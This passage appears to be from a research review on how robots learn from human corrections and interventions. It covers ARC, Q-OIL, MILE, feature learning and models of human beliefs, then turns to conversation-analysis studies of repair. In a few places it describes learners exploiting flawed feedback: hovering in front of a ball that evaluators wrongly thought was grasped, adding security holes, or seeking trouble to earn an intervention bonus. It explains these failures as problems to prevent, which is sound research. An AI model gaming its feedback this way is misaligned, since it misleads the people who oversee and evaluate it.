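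The researchers tested ARC on one arm of a humanoid robot. The arm had to stack trays, insert a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups. A person watched about eight to ten runs of each task and used a handheld controller to nudge the arm when it needed help. From these nudges, ARC learned when to make an adjustment and in which directions to look for one.

A classifier was trained on the five states before each correction to recognize when one was needed. It switched on in all ten runs without a person. A classifier trained on the states during corrections didn't switch on in any of them, probably because those states already showed the effects of the person's help.

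Its predictions were useful but far from perfect. On the marker task, it scored a state just before a correction higher than an ordinary state about 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.853), and it caught 17 of 36 correction onsets in runs it hadn't trained on. Its average precision was 0.137, well above the 0.037 expected by chance but low enough to imply many false alarms. On the cup task, its AUROC was 0.862 and its average precision was 0.340.

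To learn where, ARC looked at the geometry of the nudges. Each one is a list of seven numbers, one per joint, and could in principle point in any direction in a seven-dimensional space. In practice, two or three directions captured nearly all of the squared magnitude of the corrections, and leaving out any one run hardly changed them. (Each task had one delicate step. Corrections to a whole afternoon of housework would presumably need more directions.)

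With ARC, the robot practised on its own, trying adjustments within those directions. ARC set the size and sign of the adjustments by reinforcement learning on task success rather than by copying the nudges. The table compares the resulting policy with the original policy and with one that learned to copy the nudges.

| | Trays | Marker | Cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions kept, out of seven | 3 | 2 | 2 |
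| Share of squared correction magnitude | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Successes, original policy | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Successes, copying the corrections | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Successes, ARC | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Average success rose from 33.3% to 75.0% with ARC, while copying the corrections did no better overall than leaving the policy alone. With 12 trials per task, the success rates for individual tasks are rough, and the copying policy had a harder job because it worked with all seven joints. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another copying policy within ARC's directions and compared its adjustments with ARC's in the same states. The copying policy made much larger adjustments, with a median of 0.52° against ARC's 0.14°. Along the main direction, their adjustments had the same sign only 38% of the time. The person had shown when the robot needed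 help and which joints should move together, but ARC often learned to move them the opposite way.

The scope of ARC's gate depends on how it measures similarity, which it does using the original policy's visual features, the joint positions and the planned action. Singh and colleagues note that the gate may also vary with the person who supplied the corrections.

### How good real corrections are

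Copying people may work so badly because their interventions are often poor. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of real interventions. Eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing about 40,000 timesteps of human control. Each human action was scored as the time needed to finish the task after that action, divided by the time needed after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. In 30.1% of the intervention segments, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

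More troubling, the human's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Even coactive learning, which assumes very little, requires the corrected behaviour to be better than the original. The figures may understate how good the corrections were, because backing the arm out of a bad position temporarily reverses progress. The reference value function also came from a robot's own training and could undervalue a strategy that the robot rarely tried. But demonstrations were scored the same way and did clearly better.

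In the states where people had corrected the robot, the finished policy also tended to choose different actions from the corrections, with higher estimated value. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to tasks with several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. People can't see the robot's whole policy, so they may push it towards a different solution from its own, and a robot that copies them strictly could end up switching between the two.

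The timing of interventions didn't match the usual models either. Individual robot actions looked about equally good whether or not someone stepped in, but people tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while. A model based on recent progress identified 61% of intervention moments, against 45% for a model based on single bad actions like the one in the RLIF simulations. However, only 17.5% of the moments the progress model flagged were actual interventions.

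Q-OIL treats interventions as hints about what to explore. It adds a small reward bonus to the actions people took, and the task reward determines which of those actions the robot keeps. With a simple bonus, reinforcement learning would also raise the value of the states leading up to an intervention, and the robot would learn to get into trouble to collect the bonus. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. One uses only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first estimate for all later steps. The bonus still spreads to similar moments in which nobody intervened, because the value estimate is a neural network.

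On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, while a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never succeeded. In a coffee-bean pouring task, the rates were 70% and 30%. RLIF learned peg insertion quickly but failed to learn within the interaction budget when four people supervised simulated robots. The tasks, budgets and operators all differed, so these results don't show which method is better in general. When simulated corrections were perfect, HG-DAgger was competitive again. Copying is a reasonable way to learn from someone who is very good at the task, but few people are that good when they take over a robot that is already in trouble.

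### Pushes that no available reward explains

A robot that estimates a reward function has a different problem, which is that it may be unable to represent the reason for a correction. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a robot whose reward function includes only the mug's distance from the table. A person keeps turning the mug upright. Each push also moves the mug up or down a little, so the standard update rule keeps changing the weight on table distance, and the robot's path starts to oscillate.

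Tracking uncertainty over the weights isn't enough to prevent this, because the robot would still be asking which of its hypotheses is right. Bobu and colleagues have it also ask whether any of them fits. They use β, the reliability parameter in the noisily rational model, which is usually a fixed number. Here the robot estimates it from each push, and a low value means that the push makes little sense in terms of the features the robot knows:

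β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In this formula, u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is how heavily effort is penalized. The bracketed term is the wasted effort. Suppose height is the only known feature, k is 2 and λ is 1. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways wastes 1 unit of squared effort, so β is 1. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways wastes 16, so β is about 0.06. Someone who wanted only to lower the mug would have had little reason to push so hard sideways.

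The robot then converts β into a probability, p, that its features can explain the push. To calibrate this step, 12 people made corrections for a known purpose, and Bobu and colleagues varied which features the robot knew about. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant one. The update becomes

new weights = old weights + α × p × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

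If p is 1, this is the ordinary rule. If p is 0, nothing changes. A push that would normally raise a weight by 0.20 raises it by only 0.02 when p is 0.1. (The probability itself depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve for both numerically.)

Another 12 people tested the method on a real arm, which either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, depending on the task. Each error appeared once with a robot that had the relevant feature and once with a robot that lacked it. When the feature was missing, the robot ended significantly closer to the target behaviour with the new method than with the ordinary rule (p = 0.001), and its weights varied less. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They did not feel that the robot understood the task better, which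 makes sense because it had only learned to ignore pushes it couldn't interpret.

The estimate can be wrong in both directions. In a related test with full demonstrations, people kept a cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. In another test, the robot had the right feature, distance to the table, but it expected people to lower the cup to table height immediately. Most lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration often left the robot unsure. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a bad model of how people behave. Adding features doesn't solve the problem, because almost any single push will then fit at least one of them.

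### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when the robot infers that a feature may be missing, it asks the person for a feature trace, a movement that starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person puts the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions and at other heights.

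Each trace contains a lot of information because the feature should decrease all the way along it. A trace with 39 states gives 741 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value. The robot trains a neural network on these pairs using the noisily rational model:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Here φ is the feature being learned. The training also encourages φ to have similar starting values across all traces, and similar ending values. The robot then adds φ to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the push it couldn't explain, and updates the weights again. It still learns how much the new feature matters from the original push.

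The main baseline learned a neural-network reward from full demonstrations. With an expert teacher and a real arm, feature traces gave a more accurate reward than this baseline at every amount of data tested. Twelve other people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones, and rewards built from them beat the baseline, even though it had learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extended the approach to offline learning, where people teach the robot each feature separately before demonstrating how to combine them.

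In the user study, however, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues told people which feature to teach. The method assumes that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what they were correcting, which is plausible if the correction was about a laptop but less so if it was about something like comfort. A trace also doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn the right feature. When the network received both positions and orientations, it learned accidental correlations between them, so the reported features come from networks that received only one of the two.

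### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Feature traces still rely on moving the robot, and one movement changes several features at once. *QuickLAP* (2025), a paper on combining physical corrections with spoken explanations, calls this problem feature coupling. Ngui and colleagues avoid it with environment edits, in which the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until that motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, it can only have become acceptable because the objects moved. Their method, FERRET, learns features from these edits or from ordinary robot traces.

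They compared feature-expansive reward learning with three new models. The relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. Moving a laptop 20 cm left changes this description in much the same way as moving the hand 20 cm right, so the model can learn from either kind of trace. The other two are graph networks, which learn relations between objects on their own. They tested the models in three scenarios and trained each one with five random seeds for every number of traces.

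When the robot only had to avoid a laptop, all four models could learn to do so from robot traces, but only the relational model learned a consistent feature from environment edits. The older method didn't have enough information about the scene, and the graph networks marked far too wide an area as off limits. Environment edits led to the same results in the test with a cup beside the laptop.

In the last scenario, the robot was supposed to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. The models learned from robot traces, along with "no preference" traces in which the closed cup made every position equally acceptable. The older method had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph networks had almost no error on the closed cup. They therefore seem better at learning when to avoid an object, though they were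 worse at learning how far away to stay.

The robot's representation still limits what it can learn from an edit. When a person moves the laptop, the robot can learn that the laptop matters, but not whether the person would feel the same about a tablet or a stack of paper. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could also change an object's attributes, such as by swapping an empty cup for a full one. This works only for attributes the robot can represent, which designers currently have to specify by hand.

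### What a low confidence score leaves open

A low β is a good reason not to generalise from a push, but it doesn't show what went wrong. The robot may lack a feature, the person's hand may have slipped, or the person may have misjudged what the robot was about to do. Each cause calls for a different response, and a robot that asked for ten feature traces after every low β would waste a lot of people's time.

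The robot could also learn something false. Suppose a person shoves the coffee arm sideways because it seems to be heading for a lamp, when it was actually about to turn. The robot has no feature for lamps, so it asks for traces, and the person teaches it about distance from lamps. The robot then goes back to the original push, gives the new feature a weight, and starts taking detours around lamps it would never have hit.

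The robot can also have high confidence in a correction that rests on a misunderstanding. Someone might push the mug straight down, not realising that the arm was about to descend anyway. The push is very efficient, so the robot scores it as well explained and updates its weights in full.

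## Formal models: corrections as evidence about what the person expects of the learner

People often push a robot before anything has gone wrong, so the push is a direct response to what they predict the robot will do.

Korkmaz and Bıyık turn this idea into a formula for when people intervene, which is the basis of their method, MILE (model-based intervention learning).

### The decision to step in

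MILE uses a probit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no choices. Suppose the person would take action a if they were in control. Their chance of taking over in state s is

P(step in | a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Q is the value of an action, including what follows from it. The middle term is the average value of the actions a′ that the person thinks the robot might take, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The constant c is the cost of taking over, such as the effort of picking up the controller. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers give higher probabilities. (The full model also averages over the actions the person might choose, assuming that they are noisily rational.)

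Suppose the person's own action is worth 1.0, the robot's real next action is worth 0.9, and taking over carries a penalty of 0.5. If the person predicts the robot correctly, their chance of stepping in is Φ(1.0 − 0.9 − 0.5) = Φ(−0.4), or about 34%. If they instead give even odds to the real action and a bad one worth −1.1, the expected value of the robot's action drops to −0.1, and their chance of stepping in rises to Φ(0.6), or about 73%, even though the reward and the robot's real action are the same.

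If the robot assumed that people always foresee its actions, it could explain a 73% rate only by misestimating something else. For example, it might infer that its action was worth −0.1, which is one point too low.

Under the same formula, a person's inaction is also informative. If they correctly expected the bad action, they would step in about 95% of the time (Φ(1.6)) and hold back about 5% of the time. If they correctly expected the good one, they would hold back about 66% of the time, or about twelve times as often. This inference works only if the person knows what is coming, because someone who wrongly expects the good action will also hold back just before the bad one.

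### Training the policy and the mental model together

The robot has neither the person's values nor their expectations, so MILE trains a neural network for each. The policy learns to act as the person would, and the mental model predicts what the person thinks the robot will do.

MILE doesn't need a separate reward function. When people are noisily rational, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log-probabilities, so Korkmaz and Bıyık can replace every Q in the formula with a log-probability from the policy.

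For robot arms, the training objective has two equally weighted parts. The first scores how well the two networks together predict whether the person stepped in at each moment, including all the moments when they didn't. It updates both networks. The second scores how well the policy predicts the actions people took after taking over, and it updates only the policy. After training, the mental model is discarded and the robot uses only the policy.

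If someone steps in unexpectedly, the first part lets training reduce the error by changing either the policy's estimate of what is good or the mental model's prediction. The second part helps resolve this ambiguity by tying the policy to real human actions. In the real-robot experiments, the mental model also starts from recordings of the robot's initial behaviour, which the participants had watched too. The researchers tune the constant cost c and the spread of the normal distribution for each task, so c doesn't measure anyone's actual effort.

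### What the experiments support

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE with simulated people on four tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of training, it matched or beat all five comparison methods, including HG-DAgger and RLIF. In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, it caught up with the simulated expert within ten rounds of one episode each, then overtook it. But the simulated people decided when to step in using MILE's own formula, with a mental model trained on 100 runs of the robot's initial policy, so these results show that MILE learns efficiently from people who fit its assumptions.

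The real-robot test is more convincing. A small arm had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, starting from a policy that couldn't do it. A person supervised it with a game controller. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

Ten more people then supervised the same task, stepping in about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. Most participants rated its effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. However, MILE wasn't compared with a version that lacked the mental model, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from modelling expectations. Wang and colleagues also object that MILE's success as a learner doesn't show that people make decisions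 the way it assumes.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge assuming that people have an accurate mental model of the robot. The formula doesn't require this, as the 73% example shows, but the tests reveal little about what happens when people's mental model is wrong. Participants watched three runs of the initial policy before they began, so they probably understood the robot better than most people would understand a new one at home.

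### Where expectations come from

Another limitation they mention is that MILE predicts interventions from the current state, whereas people watch for a while before they decide. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, model how an observer's expectations develop. The observer starts with some belief about which goal the machine is pursuing, then updates it by Bayes' rule after each action:

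belief in goal ∝ initial belief × probability of the observed actions under that goal

Suppose the person watching the coffee robot thinks the arm is equally likely to descend at their table or carry on past it. They also believe that an arm that is going to descend makes a level movement half the time, and that an arm that is going past makes one 90% of the time. After three level movements, they think there is only a 15% chance that the arm will descend. Their push is reasonable given what they saw, even if the robot had planned to descend all along.

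This lets a robot use the movements it has shown people to estimate what they expect. It can also choose movements that make its goal easier to guess, which Yu and colleagues encourage by adding a bonus during training. In their experiments, with roughly 1,000 people in total, machines that took their partners' beliefs into account did better in a cooperative navigation game. But the game had only a few possible goals, and a person watching a household robot may be considering goals its designers never thought of.

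Interventions, too, depend on the learner's past behaviour. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls. They simulated supervisors who follow this pattern and used them to rank six learning methods by performance. The ranking exactly matched the one from four real supervisors. Simulated supervisors who reacted to single bad actions produced a different ranking, which favoured HG-DAgger. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't run this test with MILE's formula.

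### Feedback on what the person thought happened

People can also be wrong about what a robot has already done. Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave good feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner that applies this feedback to what the hand did will learn to hover in front of the ball, while one that applies it to what the evaluators believed the hand did will correctly learn that they want the ball grasped.

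In their formal model, the same weights appear in two sums:

real value = sum of (true amount of each feature × its weight)

feedback = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its weight)

A human belief model specifies the features, how to calculate both their true amounts and the amounts the person believes are there, and any restrictions on the weights. A learner with this model can work out the weights from the feedback, then use them to score real behaviour.

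One of their examples is an evaluator who misses a security hole in some code. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the evaluator gives a working program 5 points without noticing its security hole. A second working program has a similar hole, but the evaluator notices this one and gives the program −3. If the learner's model assumes that the evaluator saw everything, two programs with identical features have different scores. If the model includes what the evaluator believed, the mistaken first score still shows that working code is worth 5, and the second shows that a security hole is worth −8.

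The first score alone doesn't determine the weight on security holes, so a learner could even give it a positive weight and start adding holes. Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as the set of differences in real value between reward functions that would produce the same feedback. They prove that it disappears if the combinations of features the person believes they have seen span (in the linear-algebra sense) all the combinations that can really occur. So the evaluator can misread many programs without leaving any ambiguity, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem.

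Nobody has an exact belief model of a real person. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every pairing of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, perhaps prompted to think like a typical human evaluator so that it has the same blind spots. They call imitating these blind spots the most speculative part of the proposal and don't test it. The main theory also assumes that people can give numerical scores, which a push doesn't provide.

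The basic idea still applies to the coffee robot. A person who pushes the mug down because they wrongly expect the robot to keep it high is still giving evidence that they prefer a low path, though the robot's weights may already reflect that preference.

### One push with several possible causes

The identification problem is that different combinations of values, expectations and costs can produce the same behaviour. MILE's formula subtracts both the expected value of the robot's action and the cost of stepping in from the value of the person's action, so one decision can't separate the two. In the table, the person's action is always worth 1.0. In the first row, the person values the robot's real action at 0.4 and predicts it correctly. In the other two rows, the real action is worth 0.9.

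| Why the person steps in | Value they expect | Cost | Chance of stepping in | Chance after seeing the plan | Chance when both would clearly do the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike what the robot will do | 0.4 | 0.5 | 54% | 54% | 31% |
| They expect something worse than it will do | 0.4 | 0.5 | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Taking over costs them nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 54% | 54% | 50% |

Showing the robot's plan reduces interventions only if the person had the wrong expectation of what it would do. Someone who finds it easy to take over will also do so at routine moments, when the robot is plainly doing what they would have done. Making the controls harder to use wouldn't help distinguish the cases, because adding 0.5 to the effort of taking over would reduce the chance of intervention from 54% to 34% in all three.

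These tests need a lot of data. For the difference between 54% and 34% to exceed two standard errors, the robot would need nearly 50 opportunities for the person to step in with the plan visible and as many with it hidden. It would also have to behave the same way throughout, which is difficult if it is supposed to be learning.

The direction of the push gives a quicker clue. If the person pushes the arm along the route it had already planned, they probably misjudged the plan. A push in another direction is harder to interpret, because the person may just prefer a different but equally good route.

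Wang and colleagues studied the timing of 3,585 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm. A model with seven features of the arm's motion predicted the timing better than one that considered only how efficient the path was. Two of the features were meant to capture expectations, but they compared the arm with a path computed by a controller, not with what participants said they expected. The study therefore shows that several aspects of motion help predict when people make corrections, but it can't isolate the effect of a mistaken expectation. Timing did improve early guesses about where the person wanted the arm to go when combined with the position and direction of their first movement, except when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path. It added nothing by the time the person let go, usually close to the target.

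Parents face a similar decision when a child is struggling. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over*, model a parent who doesn't know how skilled the child is and lowers their estimate of that skill after each failed attempt. The parent weighs the time and frustration of waiting against the added value of the child succeeding alone. Suppose the child succeeding alone is worth 1, taking over is worth 0, and each attempt subtracts 0.22 for time and frustration. A parent who starts with a 50% estimate of success lowers it to 33%, then 25%, then 20%. After the third failure, the parent takes over because the expected benefit of another attempt, 0.20, is less than the 0.22 it subtracts.

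This parent would instead take over after the second failure if the cost rose to 0.3, the starting estimate were 33%, or the value of independent success fell to 0.8. An observer who saw only the takeover couldn't tell whether the parent was hurried or pessimistic.

To separate these causes, Shachnai and colleagues watched 60 parents while their four- and five-year-olds put on unfamiliar hockey gear in eleven steps. They had already measured how hard each step was by timing other children. Half the parents, chosen at random, read that dressing teaches useful skills. After the task, parents rated how capable their child was at putting on clothes. Parents took over more when they thought their child was less capable, when the step was harder, and when they hadn't read about the learning benefits. Harder steps led to more takeovers mainly among parents with a low opinion of their child's ability.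 Only the message was randomized, and because the ratings came after the task, a difficult session could have been a cause of low ratings as well as a result of the parent's low opinion.

### Corrections chosen to teach

So far, the person has stepped in because they expect the robot to do something bad. They might also step in because they expect it to learn something. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who chooses examples for their effect on the learner's beliefs, and a learner who takes this into account:

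P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner infers h | d)^α

P(learner infers h | d) ∝ P(teacher shows d | h) × P(h)

Here h is the idea the teacher has in mind, d is the example, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. Each line depends on the other, so the teacher and learner reason about each other.

Suppose a person wants cups kept low either everywhere or only near guests, and the robot starts out undecided. The person can correct it beside a guest or at an empty table. They correct it beside a guest. What the robot should conclude depends on how it thinks they chose that spot:

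| How the robot thinks the person chose the spot | Confidence that the rule covers only guests |
|---|---|
| At random from all spots | 50% |
| At random from the spots where the rule applies | 67% |
| To teach a learner that makes the first assumption (α = 1) | 75% |

Shafto and colleagues call the first two cases weak and strong sampling. In the teaching case, someone who wanted cups low everywhere would probably have chosen the empty table, since a correction there would have settled the question. The robot can therefore learn from the person not choosing it. If teacher and learner keep allowing for each other's reasoning, the 75% rises towards 100%.

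Shafto and colleagues found that the model fitted people's behaviour well in three experiments on teaching and learning rules, prototypes and causal structures. They also cite a study in which ten-month-olds repeatedly saw an experimenter hide a toy under one container. When the experimenter then hid it under another, the infants often kept searching under the first. They made this mistake less often when the experimenter had not called their name or made eye contact. One explanation is that these signals led the infants to treat the first hiding place as a general lesson.

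A robot could make the same mistake. If the person at the table only wanted to save one cup of coffee, they didn't choose the spot to teach anything, and the robot's extra confidence would be unjustified.

The teacher's choice also depends on what they think the learner already knows. Someone who believes the robot has learned to hold mugs upright may correct only their height, and a robot that doesn't model this belief could infer that the person doesn't care about tilt. Callaghan and colleagues designed their card-sorting learner to prevent this kind of mismatch by reporting its remaining uncertainty to teachers.

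Wanting to teach also gives people a reason to hold back. The parents who had read about the benefits of learning let their children struggle with more of the straps themselves. MILE would treat that restraint as a sign that the child was doing well enough.

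## Recorded conversation: how people signal a correction and its scope

People often correct themselves and each other in conversation, and they have far more ways to show what they mean than someone correcting a robot by pushing its arm. They can wait, hedge, repeat a word, or explain that they meant something else. Recordings of ordinary talk show which of these signals people use and how much a listener can learn from them.

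### Working from recordings

Conversation analysts study audio and video recordings of everyday talk. They transcribe the recordings, timing silences to a tenth of a second, and then go through them line by line. Their main evidence is how each person responds to what the other just said. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives the example of someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine". The answer shows that they heard a question, thought it was finished, and didn't think the other person wanted the full story. The person who asked can see this too, and can correct anything they got wrong.

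A robot is in roughly this position, since it also has to work from behaviour alone. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, explain that analysts count people as understanding each other when those people treat what they can observe as good enough to continue. If two people later discover that they came away with different ideas, the conversation still worked at the time. Analysts can't learn people's motives this way unless someone mentions them, and a recording that ends with the conversation can't show whether anyone acted differently the next day.

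### Repair without mistakes, and mistakes without repair

Most of the basic findings come from Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks's *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), which uses "repair" for everything people do about trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The trouble source is the stretch of talk that a repair addresses. Correction, in the paper's narrower sense, means replacing something wrong with something right, and is one kind of repair. Someone who breaks off to search for a surname is also doing repair, although they haven't said anything wrong.

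People also repair things that were fine and let errors pass. In one of the recordings, a speaker named Ken starts to say that the bell rang, stops, and says that the doorbell rang. In another, an Avon saleswoman describes a perfume as "the newest fragrances", and her customer says "Uhhuh" without correcting the plural. Schegloff and colleagues conclude that an audible error is neither necessary nor sufficient for repair, and that anything anyone says could turn out to be the thing that gets repaired.

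Cases like these would mislead a system that learned only from repairs and treated each one as evidence of a mistake. It would conclude that Ken's "bell" was unacceptable and that the saleswoman's grammar was acceptable, when the reverse is true.

### Leaving the speaker to fix it

A speaker has the first chance to repair their own talk, either during their turn or just after it ends. The listener can start a repair in the next turn. If the listener's answer reveals a problem, the speaker gets another chance in the turn after that. In an unpublished manuscript from about 1971, Sacks and Schegloff observe that most repair starts in one of these three turns, most often in the first and least often in the third.

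Listeners add to the speaker's advantage by holding back. In one recording, three children are playing water tag and Steven has to count to ten. After "six" he pauses and says "eleven" instead of "seven". Susan lets him reach ten, then asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Steven repeats the wrong sequence. Nancy asks, "Eleven?", and this time he says "Seven, eight, nine, ten." Neither girl tells him the missing number, though both presumably know it.

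When listeners start a repair, they usually point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. In one exchange, a speaker mentions a "waiter", his friend Al says "Wait-er?", and the speaker changes it to "Waitress, sorry". Al replies that that's better, so he evidently already knew the right word.

Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they mean a regularity in how conversation is organized, not what people like. They give many examples but no counts. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) brings together later studies, which found that speakers completed their own repairs in 16% to 24% of utterances, while other people completed them in 3% to 6%.

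Listeners often pause briefly before they point out a problem, which gives the speaker time to fix it unprompted. They may also look puzzled during the pause. Albert and de Ruiter cite measurements by Kobin Kendrick in which these responses started 400 to 600 milliseconds later than usual. The ordinary gap between speakers is 100 to 300 milliseconds, so people can probably hear the difference.

Someone who pushes a robot arm usually does none of this. They point out the trouble and fix it in one movement, before the robot has finished. In conversation this combination is the rarest kind of repair. People have a practical reason to act sooner with a robot, since a badly held mug may spill, whereas a wrong word does no harm while the speaker finishes the sentence. But interrupting can be unnecessary. If the person at the table had waited for the coffee arm to finish, as Susan waited for Steven,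 they would have seen it descend on its own.

### Softened corrections

Listeners do sometimes offer a correction, but they tend to soften it. In one recording, Ben tells his friends to listen to the pigeons, and Bill says, "Quail, I think." Ben listens again and decides it is a pigeon after all. In another, a woman says that single beds are awfully thin to sleep on, and a friend asks whether she means narrow. Other people turn the correction into a joke.

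Schegloff and colleagues' explanation for this is that a listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, and is expected to answer. So a listener who is confident of the right word should normally let the wrong one pass. Stopping to correct it makes sense mainly when they are unsure, which is why so many corrections are hedged and why people tend to hear an unhedged one as disagreement. Many of the blunt corrections in the recordings come straight after a hedged correction or a guess, as Ben's did, because someone who guesses invites the other person to say no.

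A hedge is useful to a learner because it shows how far to trust the correction. Bill's "I think" conveys some of the information that β, the reliability parameter, represents in models of pushing, and the listener can interpret it without extra learning. A hesitant push might carry similar information, but the robot would first have to learn what the same person's confident pushes feel like.

### Pointing more or less precisely

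Listeners also vary in how exactly they locate the trouble. Schegloff and colleagues rank the main forms from weakest to strongest:

| What the listener says | Example from the recordings | What the speaker can work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Huh?" or "What?" | "Huh?", after a question about whether someone ever got married | Something in the last turn caused trouble |
| A question word | "Who?", after news about Sibbie's sister | The trouble is in the mention of a person |
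| Part of the turn and a question word | "All the what?", after a complaint about semis (lorries) going by at night | The trouble is the word "semis" |
| Part of the turn, repeated | "One ten?", after someone says that they are home by then | The listener heard the time but has a problem with it |
| "You mean" and a guess | "You mean like a week from tomorrow", after someone says that they are staying until Monday | How the listener has understood the turn |

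People use stronger forms when they can. The listener in the last example started to repeat part of the turn ("Til-"), then broke off to offer the guess. If a weak form doesn't solve the problem, the next attempt is usually stronger. For example, when one woman mentions that her cousin teaches somewhere, the listener asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?"

The format "not X, Y" goes further, because it gives both what to replace and what to replace it with. A speaker says that a store has terra cotta floors, pauses, and adds, "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." The rest of the sentence stands, so the speaker is still talking about the same store's floors. A push often makes a robot move both lower and slower, and saying "not lower, slower" would make clear that the person wants only the second change.

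These forms show which part of the talk needs attention, but not which future situations the correction covers. "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." is about a single floor, but Albert and de Ruiter also describe a mother who granted a child's request only after the child repeated it with "please", presumably to teach a rule for every request. The repair dealt with only that one request, so the child had to get the general rule from elsewhere, perhaps from having the same exchange many times.

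Other corrections have no marker. Jefferson (1983), in *On exposed and embedded correction in conversation*, distinguished exposed corrections, in which the speakers stop to deal with the error, from embedded ones, in which the listener uses the right word in an otherwise ordinary reply. Albert and de Ruiter repeat one of Jefferson's examples, in which a customer talks about "wales", the salesman replies with "threads", and they settle on "threads" without mentioning the change.

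The customer generalized from this correction, at least for the next few turns. But an observer who counted only explicit corrections would have missed this one, as would a learner that waited for someone to say "no".

### Twelve languages

Most of these examples are in American English, so the habits behind them might be local customs. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, tested this with video of families and friends talking in 12 languages from eight language families. The languages included Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. The researchers looked for every repair started by a listener and found 2,053 in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes.

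They sorted these into three types that occur in every language. In an open request, such as "Huh?", the listener doesn't specify the problem. In a restricted request, such as "Who?", the listener asks about one part of the turn. In a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", the listener gives their own version and asks for confirmation. On average, the three types made up 92% of cases in each language, and most of the rest were combinations of them.

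Conditions had a large effect on which type people chose. Dingemanse and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance that a listener would use an open request instead of something more specific:

| Situation | Chance of an open request |
|---|---|
| No obvious interference or distraction | 39% |
| Noise during the trouble source | 78% |
| Two people talking at once | 76% |
| Listener busy with something else | 76% |
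| An open request has already failed | 17% |

A vague correction may therefore reflect noise or other conditions more than the mistake. If someone says "what?" to a household robot while the kettle is boiling, the robot should probably repeat itself before it changes anything.

The study also found that listeners choose the most specific form they can, even though "Huh?" is quicker to say and would leave the work to the speaker. Open requests averaged 3.7 written characters and restricted offers 13.0. The listener's extra effort reduces what the speaker has to do, so the question and answer together are usually about as long as the original turn.

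Models of physical correction, by contrast, count only the person's own effort. If people treat robots as they treat each other, they will sometimes push harder or longer than those models predict, to make their meaning clearer. A robot could mistake the extra effort for a stronger preference.

Dingemanse and colleagues counted problems of hearing and understanding in relaxed conversation, where nobody was supervising anyone, and they left out repairs that speakers started themselves. Their rates therefore don't measure how often people would correct a robot.

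### Repairs that nobody finishes

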